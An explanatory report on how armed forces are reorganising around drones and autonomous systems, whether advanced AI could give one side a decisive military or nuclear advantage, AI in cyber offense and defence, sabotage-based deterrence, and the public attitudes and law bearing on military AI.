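Air combat probably calls for a mix of cheap and expensive aircraft. Drones could fly ahead to draw fire and launch missiles, while fewer jets stayed farther back with the best sensors. The US Air Force wants its uncrewed jets for this kind of force and hopes to field thousands of them, according to CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. If Horwood and colleagues are right, the defending side should send up its aircraft in small groups even when it has many.

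The case for mixing cheap and expensive systems is clearest in ground-based air defence. Suppose 100 Shahed drones and ten ballistic missiles approach a city, and the defender fires one interceptor at each. Using only Patriots would cost $440 million. Using Coyotes against the drones and Patriots against the missiles would cost about $53 million and leave 100 more Patriots for the next attack.

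## How are armed forces reorganising around autonomous systems?

A force that buys cheap drones alongside expensive jets still has to decide who trains the operators, who buys the next version and who gives the orders. Ukraine made drones a separate branch of its armed forces. The United States plans a joint command, which would direct troops from every service. Britain set a target mix for its existing army, and China wants to use AI throughout its forces.

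| | Who is in charge | Money | People | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine: separate branch (2024) | The branch's commander, though ordinary brigades keep their own drone units | State purchases, donations and points earned for hits | Recruits directly for drone jobs | Heavy use in combat, but it counts its own hits |
| United States: joint command (planned for October 2027) | A small Pentagon office until the command exists | About $54 billion requested, most of it in doubt | New specialties, with the Army furthest ahead | None yet |
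| Britain: 20-40-40 mix (2025) | Existing army commanders | More than £4 billion promised over one parliament | Retrains an army of about the same size | A target, untested in war |
| China: "intelligentized" warfare | The Communist Party's Central Military Commission | No published share of the defence budget | A new force to run military networks | Parades and exercises |

### Ukraine, Britain and China

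President Zelensky ordered the creation of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces in February 2024, and Russia started its own in 2025. Robert Brovdi, who took over the Ukrainian branch in June 2025, has claimed that it has about 2% of the country's troops and scores about a third of their hits. That would mean its members score roughly 25 times as many hits per head as the rest of the troops. This ratio is a poor guide to what a new branch would achieve elsewhere, because the rest include medics, drivers and infantry in the trenches, and because the branch absorbed some of the best existing drone units.

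Ukrainian drone units get money and equipment in several ways. Ruzic describes charities that raise funds for a particular battlefield need within days, and a government programme, Brave1, that moves commercial technology into combat within weeks. Units also earn points for hits they can prove on video and spend them on more drones. The points direct drones to units that use them well, but they also favour units with easy targets. Ruzic thinks that other countries could copy parts of Ukraine's approach, such as placing engineers with combat units, but that the approach as a whole depends on a threat to national survival.

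Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 set the army a mix of 20% crewed platforms, 40% reusable ones, such as drones that survive several missions, and 40% consumables, such as shells and one-way drones. General Roly Walker, the head of the army, has described these percentages as shares of lethality. That makes more sense than counting objects, which would allow a unit with 50 armoured vehicles only 100 consumables, and its guns might fire that many shells in minutes. But shares of lethality are hard to audit, because when a drone finds a tank and a gun destroys it, the kill could be credited to either. The review kept the regular army at about 73,000, so most operators of the new systems will have to come from existing jobs.

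China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. In 2024 the Central Military Commission broke up the Strategic Support Force, which had handled space, cyber and electronic warfare, and created an Information Support Force to run networks. Ruzic argues that China's advantage comes from its institutions, because the state directs commercial AI into military use and sets technical standards for both sectors. He also cites two articles in the army's newspaper on "dissipative warfare", which aims to create lasting disorder in an enemy's military, political and economic systems. In his reading, China would act while Western forces were still carrying out human review. The articles show what some Chinese officers want, though, and Ruzic concedes that he infers China's practice from public signs, as China has not fought a major war since 1979.

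### The American plan, from Replicator to AUTOWARCOM

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, an initiative to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline, American press reports put deliveries in the hundreds. A congressional official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* said the lesson was that somebody also has to turn the machines into forces commanders can use.

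Replicator's successor is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Its budget was $225.9 million, and the Pentagon requested more than $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command*. The request is about 240 times the earlier budget.

In April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that he would create a command for autonomous warfare under one of the existing joint commands. He set up a purchasing office first. His memo of 29 June gives the office power to change the services' budget requests for drones, set technical standards and stop the fielding of any system in its portfolio (Department of War, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, 2026). The portfolio covers small drones, most robot boats, ground vehicles, swarming software and counter-drone weapons. It excludes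 the largest programmes, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The office has no authority over how commanders use their forces in battle.

On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AUTOWARCOM, to be led by a four-star officer. Military Times reported that it would have "service-like authorities", meaning powers over money, equipment and people that normally belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force. Owen West, the director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, lead Project Agincourt, the one-year effort to prepare the command. In a letter of 19 October they promised that results from exercises and combat would determine which systems to buy in quantity and which to drop, and that each regional commander would choose a different mix. The letter gave no date for the first tests, according to MeriTalk's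 *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

*Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026) reports that, a day after Hegseth's speech, the Army ordered the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and a single executive post for buying autonomous systems. It also ordered new force structure in at least six kinds of formation, including aviation, armour and supply.

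The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a rival command in June. Its Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command would have its own budget line, career fields and authority to test equipment, but more limited purchasing powers than Hegseth wants. The bill would allow, but not require, the Pentagon to create this command. The president can already establish a joint command without a new law, as the National Law Review points out. The Senate would still have to confirm its commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation.

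Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November requires the Pentagon to direct the services on robotics careers by 4 December, consult Congress on the command's new powers by 31 December and send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't legislate, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

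Congress may well not support the Pentagon's plan to establish AUTOWARCOM. In early December negotiators had not finished the annual defence authorisation act, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts from the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee.

The funding is less certain than the legal powers. The administration put nearly all of the $54 billion into a separate $350 billion reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The same House chairman said a bill that size "is not going to happen", though one with about $100 billion for defence might, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. Senate appropriators instead offered the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group an additional $3 billion through the ordinary budget,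 as MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports. That is 13 times its previous budget but less than 6% of the request. AUTOWARCOM could therefore open on time with only a small part of the money its planners wanted.

### What has to change besides the drones

Hegseth named Project Agincourt after the 1415 battle in which English archers with longbows beat a larger French army. The longbow was already an old weapon, and England's advantage owed a great deal to training, since a royal order of 1363 had required men to practise archery on Sundays and holidays. Adopting drones also takes more than buying them. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, a RAND paper, that the Pentagon must change its doctrine, training, personnel rules and facilities along with its equipment.

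Career fields matter because they keep trained people in the job. Suppose an army needs 6,000 drone operators. If each serves for two years before returning to the infantry, the army must train 3,000 a year. If they stay for six years, it needs to train only 1,000 a year, and it also gets sergeants who have flown several generations of drones. The US Army now wants to place its 15X specialists, who operate tactical drones, in every unit that could use them.

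Operators also need somewhere realistic to train. On the 5.8-gigahertz band that many cheap drones use for video, only about eight can fly close together without their signals interfering, so a brigade has to ration frequencies. It also has to practise under jamming, which is hard to do at home because jamming can disrupt civilian aircraft and phones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises American forces for incorporating recent battlefield lessons into training slowly and incompletely.

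Units near the front can't send every broken drone motor back to the manufacturer. Both houses of Congress put "right to repair" provisions in their bills to help the services fix their own equipment, but Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* suggests that major reforms may not survive in the final act. The 2027 budget request includes $13.5 billion for a network to supply and maintain uncrewed systems, compared with $16.9 billion to buy them, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar*.

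Armed forces have to maintain the software that runs autonomous systems. In Ukraine, developers work close to combat units and send out updates under fire, and German companies update their systems there after hearing from users. An army that wants to do this in peacetime has to write contracts that pay for continual changes and decide who may approve them. Requiring months of testing for every update would make quick updates impossible, but an untested update could ground a whole fleet or make it attack the wrong targets. One compromise is to let a unit's engineers change radio settings overnight but send any change to target recognition back to a test range.

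Building up manufacturing may be the slowest part of the reorganisation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that mass production of autonomous drones in the United States would require non-Chinese components that don't yet exist. A stockpile of motors, batteries and magnets could cover the first months of a war, and would go out of date more slowly than finished drones. After that, production would depend on factories kept open in peacetime by regular orders. The Senate appropriators similarly say that one-time infusions of cash won't be enough.

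### Does a separate command help?

Supporters of a separate command think the existing services will always put their own ships, tanks and aircraft first. The history of special operations forces supports their argument. In 1980 a force assembled from different services for the mission tried to rescue American hostages in Iran. The attempt failed in the desert and eight servicemen died. In 1986 Congress passed a law creating Special Operations Command, over the Pentagon's objections, and gave it its own budget line. The Pentagon didn't hand over control of that budget until 1989. The command now buys its own specialised equipment, while the services still pay its troops and supply their standard kit.

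Cyber Command is the less encouraging precedent for AUTOWARCOM. It opened in 2010 and relied on the military services to recruit and train its people. A critic quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can the Latest Plan for CYBERCOM Stave Off Calls for a New Service?* blames its difficulties on cyber being no service's first priority. AUTOWARCOM could face the same difficulties if it lacks its own money and influence over careers.

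Opponents worry more about separating drones from the troops who need them. According to the Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*, Mark Cancian of CSIS told Defense One that drone operations have to be closely integrated with the forces doing the fighting, and that putting them under a distant central command would be "a very bad idea". He would prefer something like the Missile Defense Agency, which develops systems and hands them to the services. The Air & Space Forces Association, which supports the Air Force and Space Force, also objected to the Senate's version, saying it would complicate buying and using drones.

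Cancian's objection is strong if AUTOWARCOM flies everyone's drones, but much weaker if it buys them and trains people. The plans mostly suggest the second role. The June memo leaves battlefield use alone, and the October letter lets regional commanders choose their own mix. A separate headquarters also needn't keep control in battle, since regional commanders usually direct Special Operations Command's troops. But that comparison is limited, because nearly every platoon may need a drone, while most soldiers never need to be commandos.

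Tanks are a closer parallel. In 1920 Congress abolished the US Army's Tank Corps and gave its tanks to the infantry, which used them mainly to support riflemen. The Army created a separate Armored Force only in July 1940, after German tanks helped overrun France. That force gave tanks a powerful sponsor, but its divisions combined them with infantry and artillery. Ukraine has a similar arrangement, with a specialist branch and drone units in ordinary brigades. A congressional staffer quoted by Inside Unmanned Systems described another version, in which a central authority manages the technology while it is new and later returns some of its functions to the services.

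### What have armed forces given up to pay for it?

The clearest example of a force giving up existing weapons to pay for new equipment predates these plans. From 2020, the US Marine Corps gave up all its tanks and planned to cut most of its cannon batteries, using the savings for missiles, drones and other equipment.

The US Army has cut less decisively. In 2024 it cancelled a new scout helicopter after spending about $2 billion on it, partly because drones and satellites could do more of the scouting. It also retired two older kinds of drone. The Department of Defense (2025) ordered it to streamline its force structure and put uncrewed systems in every division by the end of 2026. The Army then stopped buying Humvees and the M10 Booker, a new light tank, and planned to cut about 6,500 of its 30,000 active-duty aviation posts. For 2027 it proposed buying fewer Black Hawk and Apache helicopters.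 Senate appropriators agreed but added money for six more Chinooks.

Britain announced in November 2024 that it would retire two amphibious assault ships, a frigate, its Puma helicopters, its oldest Chinooks and its Watchkeeper drones. The government expected this to save up to £500 million over five years, about an eighth of what it later promised for autonomous systems.

Most of the American expansion was to be funded with new money rather than savings. The administration asked for its $54 billion on top of the regular budget, so no service had to give up a large programme. Hegseth wants a "high-low mix" of expensive and cheap weapons, and the expensive ones still have powerful backers. While Congress was questioning the money for AUTOWARCOM, the White House sought special treatment for a new battleship in the next stopgap funding bill.

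## Could advanced AI give one side a decisive advantage?

A planned reorganisation such as AUTOWARCOM gives an armed force years to adapt to new weapons, but a sudden breakthrough in AI might not. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) warned the US Senate that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". By AGI he means AI at least as intelligent as humans across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. His example is software that finds holes in an enemy's cyber defences so well that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to strike back in cyberspace. He wants the government to look for ways of building wonder weapons and to plan for China getting ahead. Mitre, a vice president of RAND, based the testimony on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd.

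### What would have to go right

A lead in AI gives a decisive advantage only if the leader is far enough ahead, turns the AI into something its forces can use, does so before a rival has a countermeasure, and is willing to use it. If each of these four conditions had an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones were, the chance of meeting all four would be 41%. At 50% each, it would be 6%.

The first three depend on timing. Suppose one country reaches AGI six months before its rival and uses it to design a better submarine-hunting drone, which takes 36 months to test and build. The rival starts work with its own AGI in month six and takes 24 months to find a countermeasure, so the countermeasure is ready in month 30, six months before the drone. If the weapon is instead software that takes one month to deploy and six to counter, the leader has an advantage from month one to month 12.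 Secrecy would lengthen that period, because the rival can't counter a weapon it doesn't know about. A decisive surprise is therefore more likely to come from software than from ships or aircraft.

People who expect a decisive lead usually also expect AI to speed up its own development. If research ran ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. But factories and sea trials would not speed up as much. James Fearon, a political scientist, makes this point in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He writes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to pass through thousands of small decisions by people whose interests conflict.

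### Why inventors don't always win

A revolution in military affairs is a new way of fighting that makes older methods obsolete. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, traces the idea to Soviet theorists of the 1980s, who feared that American sensors and guided weapons would cancel out the Soviet advantage in troops. To judge whether one is under way, CSET looks for new technology, new military systems that use it, new ways of operating and new organisations. It found that AI had produced a lot of new technology but had done little to change how the United States and China organised their forces or fought. That assessment predates the plans for AUTOWARCOM, but the command does not exist yet, so it has not changed how forces fight.

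The inventor of a military technology can lose its lead, as Britain did with the aircraft carrier. Its navy invented the carrier in 1918 but at first wanted the aircraft mainly to spot targets for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies turned carriers into mobile airfields. Michael Horowitz describes this case in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. In his theory, how quickly an innovation spreads depends on its cost and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Software that labels drone video is fairly easy to adopt, but a swarm that replaces fighter pilots threatens the people who run the air force.

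Horowitz expects military uses of AI to spread quickly if they resemble commercial ones, which would shorten any lead. A lead should last longer if the important uses come from secret defence research, or if only the richest countries can afford the computing. He was writing in 2018 about narrow AI, and AGI might weaken his theory by helping a force write new doctrine and train its people, though fighter pilots would still have to be persuaded to accept the changes.

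Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) puts more weight on how armies use what they have, which he calls force employment. In his account, armies have survived ever deadlier weapons since the First World War by using cover, spreading out, moving in small groups and firing to keep the enemy's heads down. He attributes the one-sided American victory over Iraq in 1991 to advanced weapons combined with Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions. If he is right, a weapon designed by AGI would devastate an army in the open but do much less damage to one that had dispersed and dug in, as troops in Ukraine have learned to do. But his theory is about ground combat and applies less to an attack on a computer network.

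### Could AI hide forces better than it finds them?

Dispersing won't protect an army if the enemy can see every vehicle, but Burdette and his colleagues at RAND expect AI to greatly help forces that are trying to hide, through what they call "fog of war machines". According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, this software would direct decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move troops while no satellite was overhead. It might even reveal some real forces to add to the confusion.

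*Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) argues that the side hiding its forces may have better data than the side searching for them. An army can record its own launchers from every angle and train software on the recordings. One program produces fake signals while another tries to spot them, and both improve. The enemy has to learn from whatever it can observe, and the hiding side can mix fakes into its real radio traffic so that the enemy rarely gets a clean example.

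Suppose an army has 20 missile launchers and 180 decoys, and the enemy can't tell them apart. The enemy would need 200 missiles to be sure of hitting every launcher, even if no missile missed. If better software correctly flagged 90% of the launchers and wrongly flagged 10% of the decoys, the enemy could destroy 18 launchers with 36 missiles. That would be a major success in a conventional campaign, but if the launchers carried nuclear weapons, the two survivors could still destroy cities.

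The RAND team also argues that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, partly because it is difficult to work out which sightings belong to the same object. If 20 identical trucks appear in each of two satellite pictures, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair them up, but a computer can find the best pairing quickly. With three or more pictures, no known method is quick in every case.

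If no such method exists, as most computer scientists believe, a finder can't be sure of getting the best answer in a reasonable time. But a truck can't jump 100 kilometres between pictures, so in practice software can discard most possible matches. To benefit from NP-hardness, a hider therefore has to create difficult cases, for example by sending launchers and decoys through the same junction between satellite passes. Geist and Blumenthal make a more modest argument that is easier to defend. They say finders have to rely on approximations, which are sometimes wrong, and a hider can learn to exploit the errors.

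Deception can be expensive and can backfire. A decoy may have to match a launcher's shape, heat, radar reflection and movement, and every extra sensor makes a convincing fake more expensive. A spy who steals the list of decoys can ruin the whole plan. Geist and Blumenthal concede that a deception the enemy sees through is worse than useless, and that commanders have often preferred to use the resources for fighting. The publications that support the RAND argument are also not fully independent of each other, because Geist helped write the RAND report and Fearon relies on Geist's book about nuclear deterrence.

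If hiders gain the advantage, that may not be reassuring, because deception can help attackers as well as defenders. Geist and Blumenthal also expect governments to feel less secure when they can no longer judge who is stronger.

### Does better code help the attacker or the defender?

Experts have argued for decades about whether cyberspace favours the attacker. More of them lean towards yes than no, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), but there is no consensus. The usual reason given for an attacker's advantage is that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to protect everything. The RAND team expects AI to reduce this advantage over time by writing code with fewer flaws. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) adds that once a defender has patched a flaw, no attacker can use it again.

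*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) shows how the same improvement on both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them separately, each with the same chance of finding any given flaw, and the defender patches every flaw it finds.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker knows and the defender hasn't patched |
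|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

The attacker's advantage grows until each side finds half of the flaws, then shrinks. Even when each side finds 99% of them, the attacker has about a 63% chance of holding at least one usable flaw. Real defenders also take time to install patches. A warship or an air-defence battery may run old software that nobody can safely update during a mission.

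The evidence from 2026 seems to fit the attacker's half of the table better. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a comparison of AI agents with people in cyber operations. In June the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to act within months, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. Schneier on Security said in April that the software AI writes is generally full of vulnerabilities, partly because the people asking for it don't understand security. In a separate review, Aspen Digital reports that a falling share of applications has a major flaw, but the backlog of unfixed problems is growing and AI isn't yet making software more secure.

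None of this disproves RAND's prediction, which is about the longer term. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also says AI could eventually favour defenders, provided that they keep investing. Cost could prevent this, because the most capable AI needs a lot of computing power, as *Tipping the Scales* (2025) points out. A defender with 1,000 systems may be unable to afford a thorough search of them all, while an attacker can pay to search ten. Defenders who use AI to monitor their networks also give attackers a new target, since anyone who takes over that AI may get access to everything it protects.

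A country that passed through the dangerous middle stages in the table a year before its rival might do serious damage. But Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" would require it to disable every important system at once, including those not connected to the internet, and keep them disabled. Fearon expects the fear of hidden intrusions to make both sides more cautious about starting complex operations. He also accepts that one side could instead clear its own networks of intruders while shutting down the enemy's communications, which would greatly help a conventional attack for a short time. The victim could still retaliate with missiles.

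### Could one side disarm a nuclear power?

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told Rodriguez that nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. An attacker could try to prevent retaliation by destroying the other side's nuclear weapons on the ground and at sea, cutting its leaders off from those weapons, or shooting down the missiles after launch.

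Mobile launchers survive by moving. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) discusses Daryl Press and Keir Lieber's argument that satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, together with drones and other sensors, could track launchers in real time. A launcher moving at 50 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres between passes, so if the attacker had only satellites, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If each warhead destroyed launchers within four kilometres, the attacker would need at least 25 to cover that area. If software kept track of the launcher between passes, one or two might be enough. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* expresses doubt that AI would improve tracking that much, and the defender could respond by using decoys and tunnels or shooting down the drones.

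Submarines are harder to find because radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them. If submarines patrolled an area of ten million square kilometres, covering it would take about 32,000 sensors that could each hear them ten kilometres away. If software extended that range to 100 kilometres, about 320 sensors would be enough. Extending the range that far is difficult because sound that spreads evenly in all directions is 100 times weaker at ten times the distance, while the background noise stays the same. Software can recover some faint sounds by comparing recordings from many sensors, but navies can also build quieter submarines.

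Having many weapons also protects the defender. If an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the attempts were independent, its chance of destroying all ten would be only about 60%. At 99% each, it would be about 90%. A single American Ohio-class submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each. Glaser estimates in *The End of MAD* that tens or low hundreds of nuclear weapons could destroy a society, so one surviving submarine might carry enough to do that.

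The attempts may not be independent. A new way of detecting submarines might find all ten or none, which would make complete success more likely than multiplying the individual odds implies. But the attacker couldn't rehearse the operation against the real enemy, and Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chances of success when thousands of untested steps have to work.

Cutting a country's leaders off from their nuclear weapons would probably gain an attacker only a little time, unless the attacker also destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed. Missile defences have to cope with decoys and with missiles that change course unpredictably, and a desperate government could deliver a nuclear bomb another way, such as by undersea drone.

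Others think the risk is greater. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could change the odds of a successful first strike by the mid-2030s. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, agrees that a large technological lead could make such a strike possible, but argues that success would be too uncertain to justify the risk. It suggests that the leading state might instead weaken its rival in steps too small to provoke retaliation, or persuade it not to retaliate. Fearon's argument is weaker against small steps, because a threat to destroy cities is hard to believe when the provocation is minor.

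Fearon's argument is strongest when applied to invading a nuclear-armed country. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and a stronger American economy or better drones would not change that. But most countries have no nuclear weapons. A lead in AI could decide a war against one of them, or a war with a nuclear power over territory it doesn't consider vital.

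### When belief matters more than the facts

A government may act on a fear that its nuclear forces are vulnerable even if they aren't. Fearon notes that Russia's worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, even though no existing defence could stop a large Russian missile attack. A government that expected AI to expose its submarines might prepare to launch its missiles at the first warning of an attack, or let more officers order their use. Either step would make its forces harder to disarm but an accidental war more likely. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is improbable and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

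Fear could also lead a state to launch a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme before it succeeds. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House collection, lists possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power supplies and researchers. The methods range from cyberattack and sabotage to assassination and missiles.

Such an attack might tempt a leader who thinks the rival is likely to win the AI race. Suppose the rival's victory would cause 100 points of harm to the leader's country, attacking would cause 30, and an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the rival. If the rival is otherwise certain to win, attacking prevents 50 points of harm on average, more than it causes. If the leader thinks the rival has only a 40% chance of winning, attacking prevents 20 points, less than it causes. The break-even point is 60%, so two leaders with the same weapons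 and intelligence reports could make opposite choices if they estimate the rival's chances differently.

Mueller's three ways to prevent these attacks each change a different number in the calculation. Protecting data centres and spreading them out might cut the attack's chance of success to 25%, so it could never reduce the attacker's expected harm by more than 25 points. A credible threat of retaliation might raise the attacker's expected losses from attacking to 60. Reassurance, for example through shared research or inspections, would lower the expected harm from the rival's success. But protection is expensive and may slow the defender's own research. A state may hope to escape retaliation by keeping its sabotage secret, and a rival may not believe reassurances.

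An attack may also gain very little time. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. In 2026 President Trump was considering new strikes on Iran's nuclear programme within months of the 13,000-target campaign.

Experts disagree about whether a faster race would make these attacks less likely. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI, when states can't tell how far ahead their rivals are, so a quick and transparent race might be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage argues that competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on transparency, and states that think they are racing for military supremacy have good reasons to keep secrets.

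### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon. The paper describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI expects them to sabotage its project. It argues that something like MAIM already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. To make MAIM more stable, it proposes that states agree on which projects would provoke sabotage, keep data centres away from cities and share more information about their work.

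The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack. Under MAIM, a state has to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, based on a guess about research it can't easily observe. The rival's breakthrough may come from a better algorithm that requires no new data centre. If the rival has already trained a dangerous model, destroying one site won't delete copies stored elsewhere.

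The threat of sabotage may also fail to restrain the side that is behind. Mueller, drawing on an earlier RAND commentary that he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, compares this to a chess player trading a rook for the opponent's queen. A state with a weak AI programme could accept losing it in return for crippling a much stronger one. To be deterred, it would need to fear some other punishment, but threats of wider retaliation are less believable when the first attack was small or secret.

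MAIM also assumes that the second-place state wants to stop the leader. Mueller thinks China might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work and put it to better use. If so, bombing the leading laboratory would destroy the work China's spies were trying to steal.

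## What do armed forces, companies and civil groups hope for and fear, and which rules apply?

A government that believes it is in a race for military AI has a strong reason to reject limits on its own weapons. In November 2026 the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a plan to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, although about 100 states supported it. For now, limits on military AI come from the general law of armed conflict, each country's own policies and the terms on which companies sell their software.

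### What supporters hope for

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, says AI can help protect American troops, make strikes more precise so that they harm fewer civilians, and keep the United States ahead of its rivals in technology.

The hope of protecting troops has the most support from experience. An army can lose a drone without losing a crew, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* notes that drones have reduced the risk to pilots in Ukraine. But opposing forces then hunt the drone operators, as the Ukrainian crews did near Borysivka.

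Greater accuracy is harder to demonstrate. Several targeting experts hope more AI would correct mistakes in targeting data, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. For example, software could compare each proposed target with public websites such as Google Maps and flag any discrepancy for a person to review. Such a check might have caught the outdated entry for the school in Minab, if the public map was right and somebody acted on the warning.

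Smaller or outnumbered forces hope to deter a larger enemy with cheap autonomous systems. When Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator in 2023, she presented such systems as an answer to China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. Thousands of drones could convince an enemy that its losses in an invasion would be too high, but only if it knows about the drones and believes they will work. The enemy can also buy drones of its own, which could weaken the deterrent.

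### What critics fear

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil groups, wants new international law to ensure human control over force. Its website, which carries *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, also warns about racial bias and "digital dehumanisation", the campaign's term for the way technology reduces human value. Better software could reduce bias, but it wouldn't satisfy people who think a machine should never decide to kill anyone. UN Secretary-General António Guterres raises this kind of moral objection when he calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant".

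Critics also fear that governments will go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers die. Supporters welcome these lower losses, and Lin-Greenberg's war game suggests that they can also stop a small clash from growing. Other critics worry that nobody will be responsible for wrongful deaths, which philosophers call the responsibility gap.

The fear of proliferation is well founded. The Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia carried a commercial Nvidia computer. Recognition models are also harder to contain than missile factories, which a state can guard, because a stolen model can be copied in minutes. Hegseth agrees that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing have spread precise weapons widely, and he treats this as a reason to build more of them.

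Forces that need few people could also make repression easier. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. A ruler who needs 100 drone operators to clear a capital's squares, rather than 5,000 soldiers, can much more easily find enough people who will obey. The machines would still need people to maintain and load them, and those people could refuse, but they wouldn't have to face the crowd.

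The White House memorandum criticizes dependence on single suppliers and calls for a supply chain that nobody can cut during a conflict. It also accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight.

### What surveys show

In late 2020 the polling company Ipsos surveyed adults in 28 countries. About six in ten opposed using lethal autonomous weapons, and about one in five supported it. Opponents' most common reason was that machines should not be allowed to kill. The campaign Stop Killer Robots paid for the poll, and the answers may depend on the wording. In experiments that Michael Horowitz published in 2016, Americans were more supportive of autonomous weapons when they read that other countries were developing them or that the weapons would protect American troops.

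AI researchers oppose some military uses of AI much more than others. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019 and found that 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, while 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. In Lushenko's October 2023 survey, American war college students trusted AI more when people kept some control over it. These surveys predate the war with Iran, so they can't show what people think now.

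### What the law requires of any attack

The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, whatever the weapon. Much of it appears in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Before a commander sends a drone to search a road for enemy fuel trucks, the state should review whether the drone is lawful at all. A weapon that nobody can aim at a particular military target would fail that review.

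The commander must then distinguish military targets from civilians and their property. A fuel truck is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Under the rule of proportionality, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The law provides no formula for comparing the two, so the commander must use judgment.

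The commander must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing a weapon and a time that reduce civilian harm, and cancelling the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The law also protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

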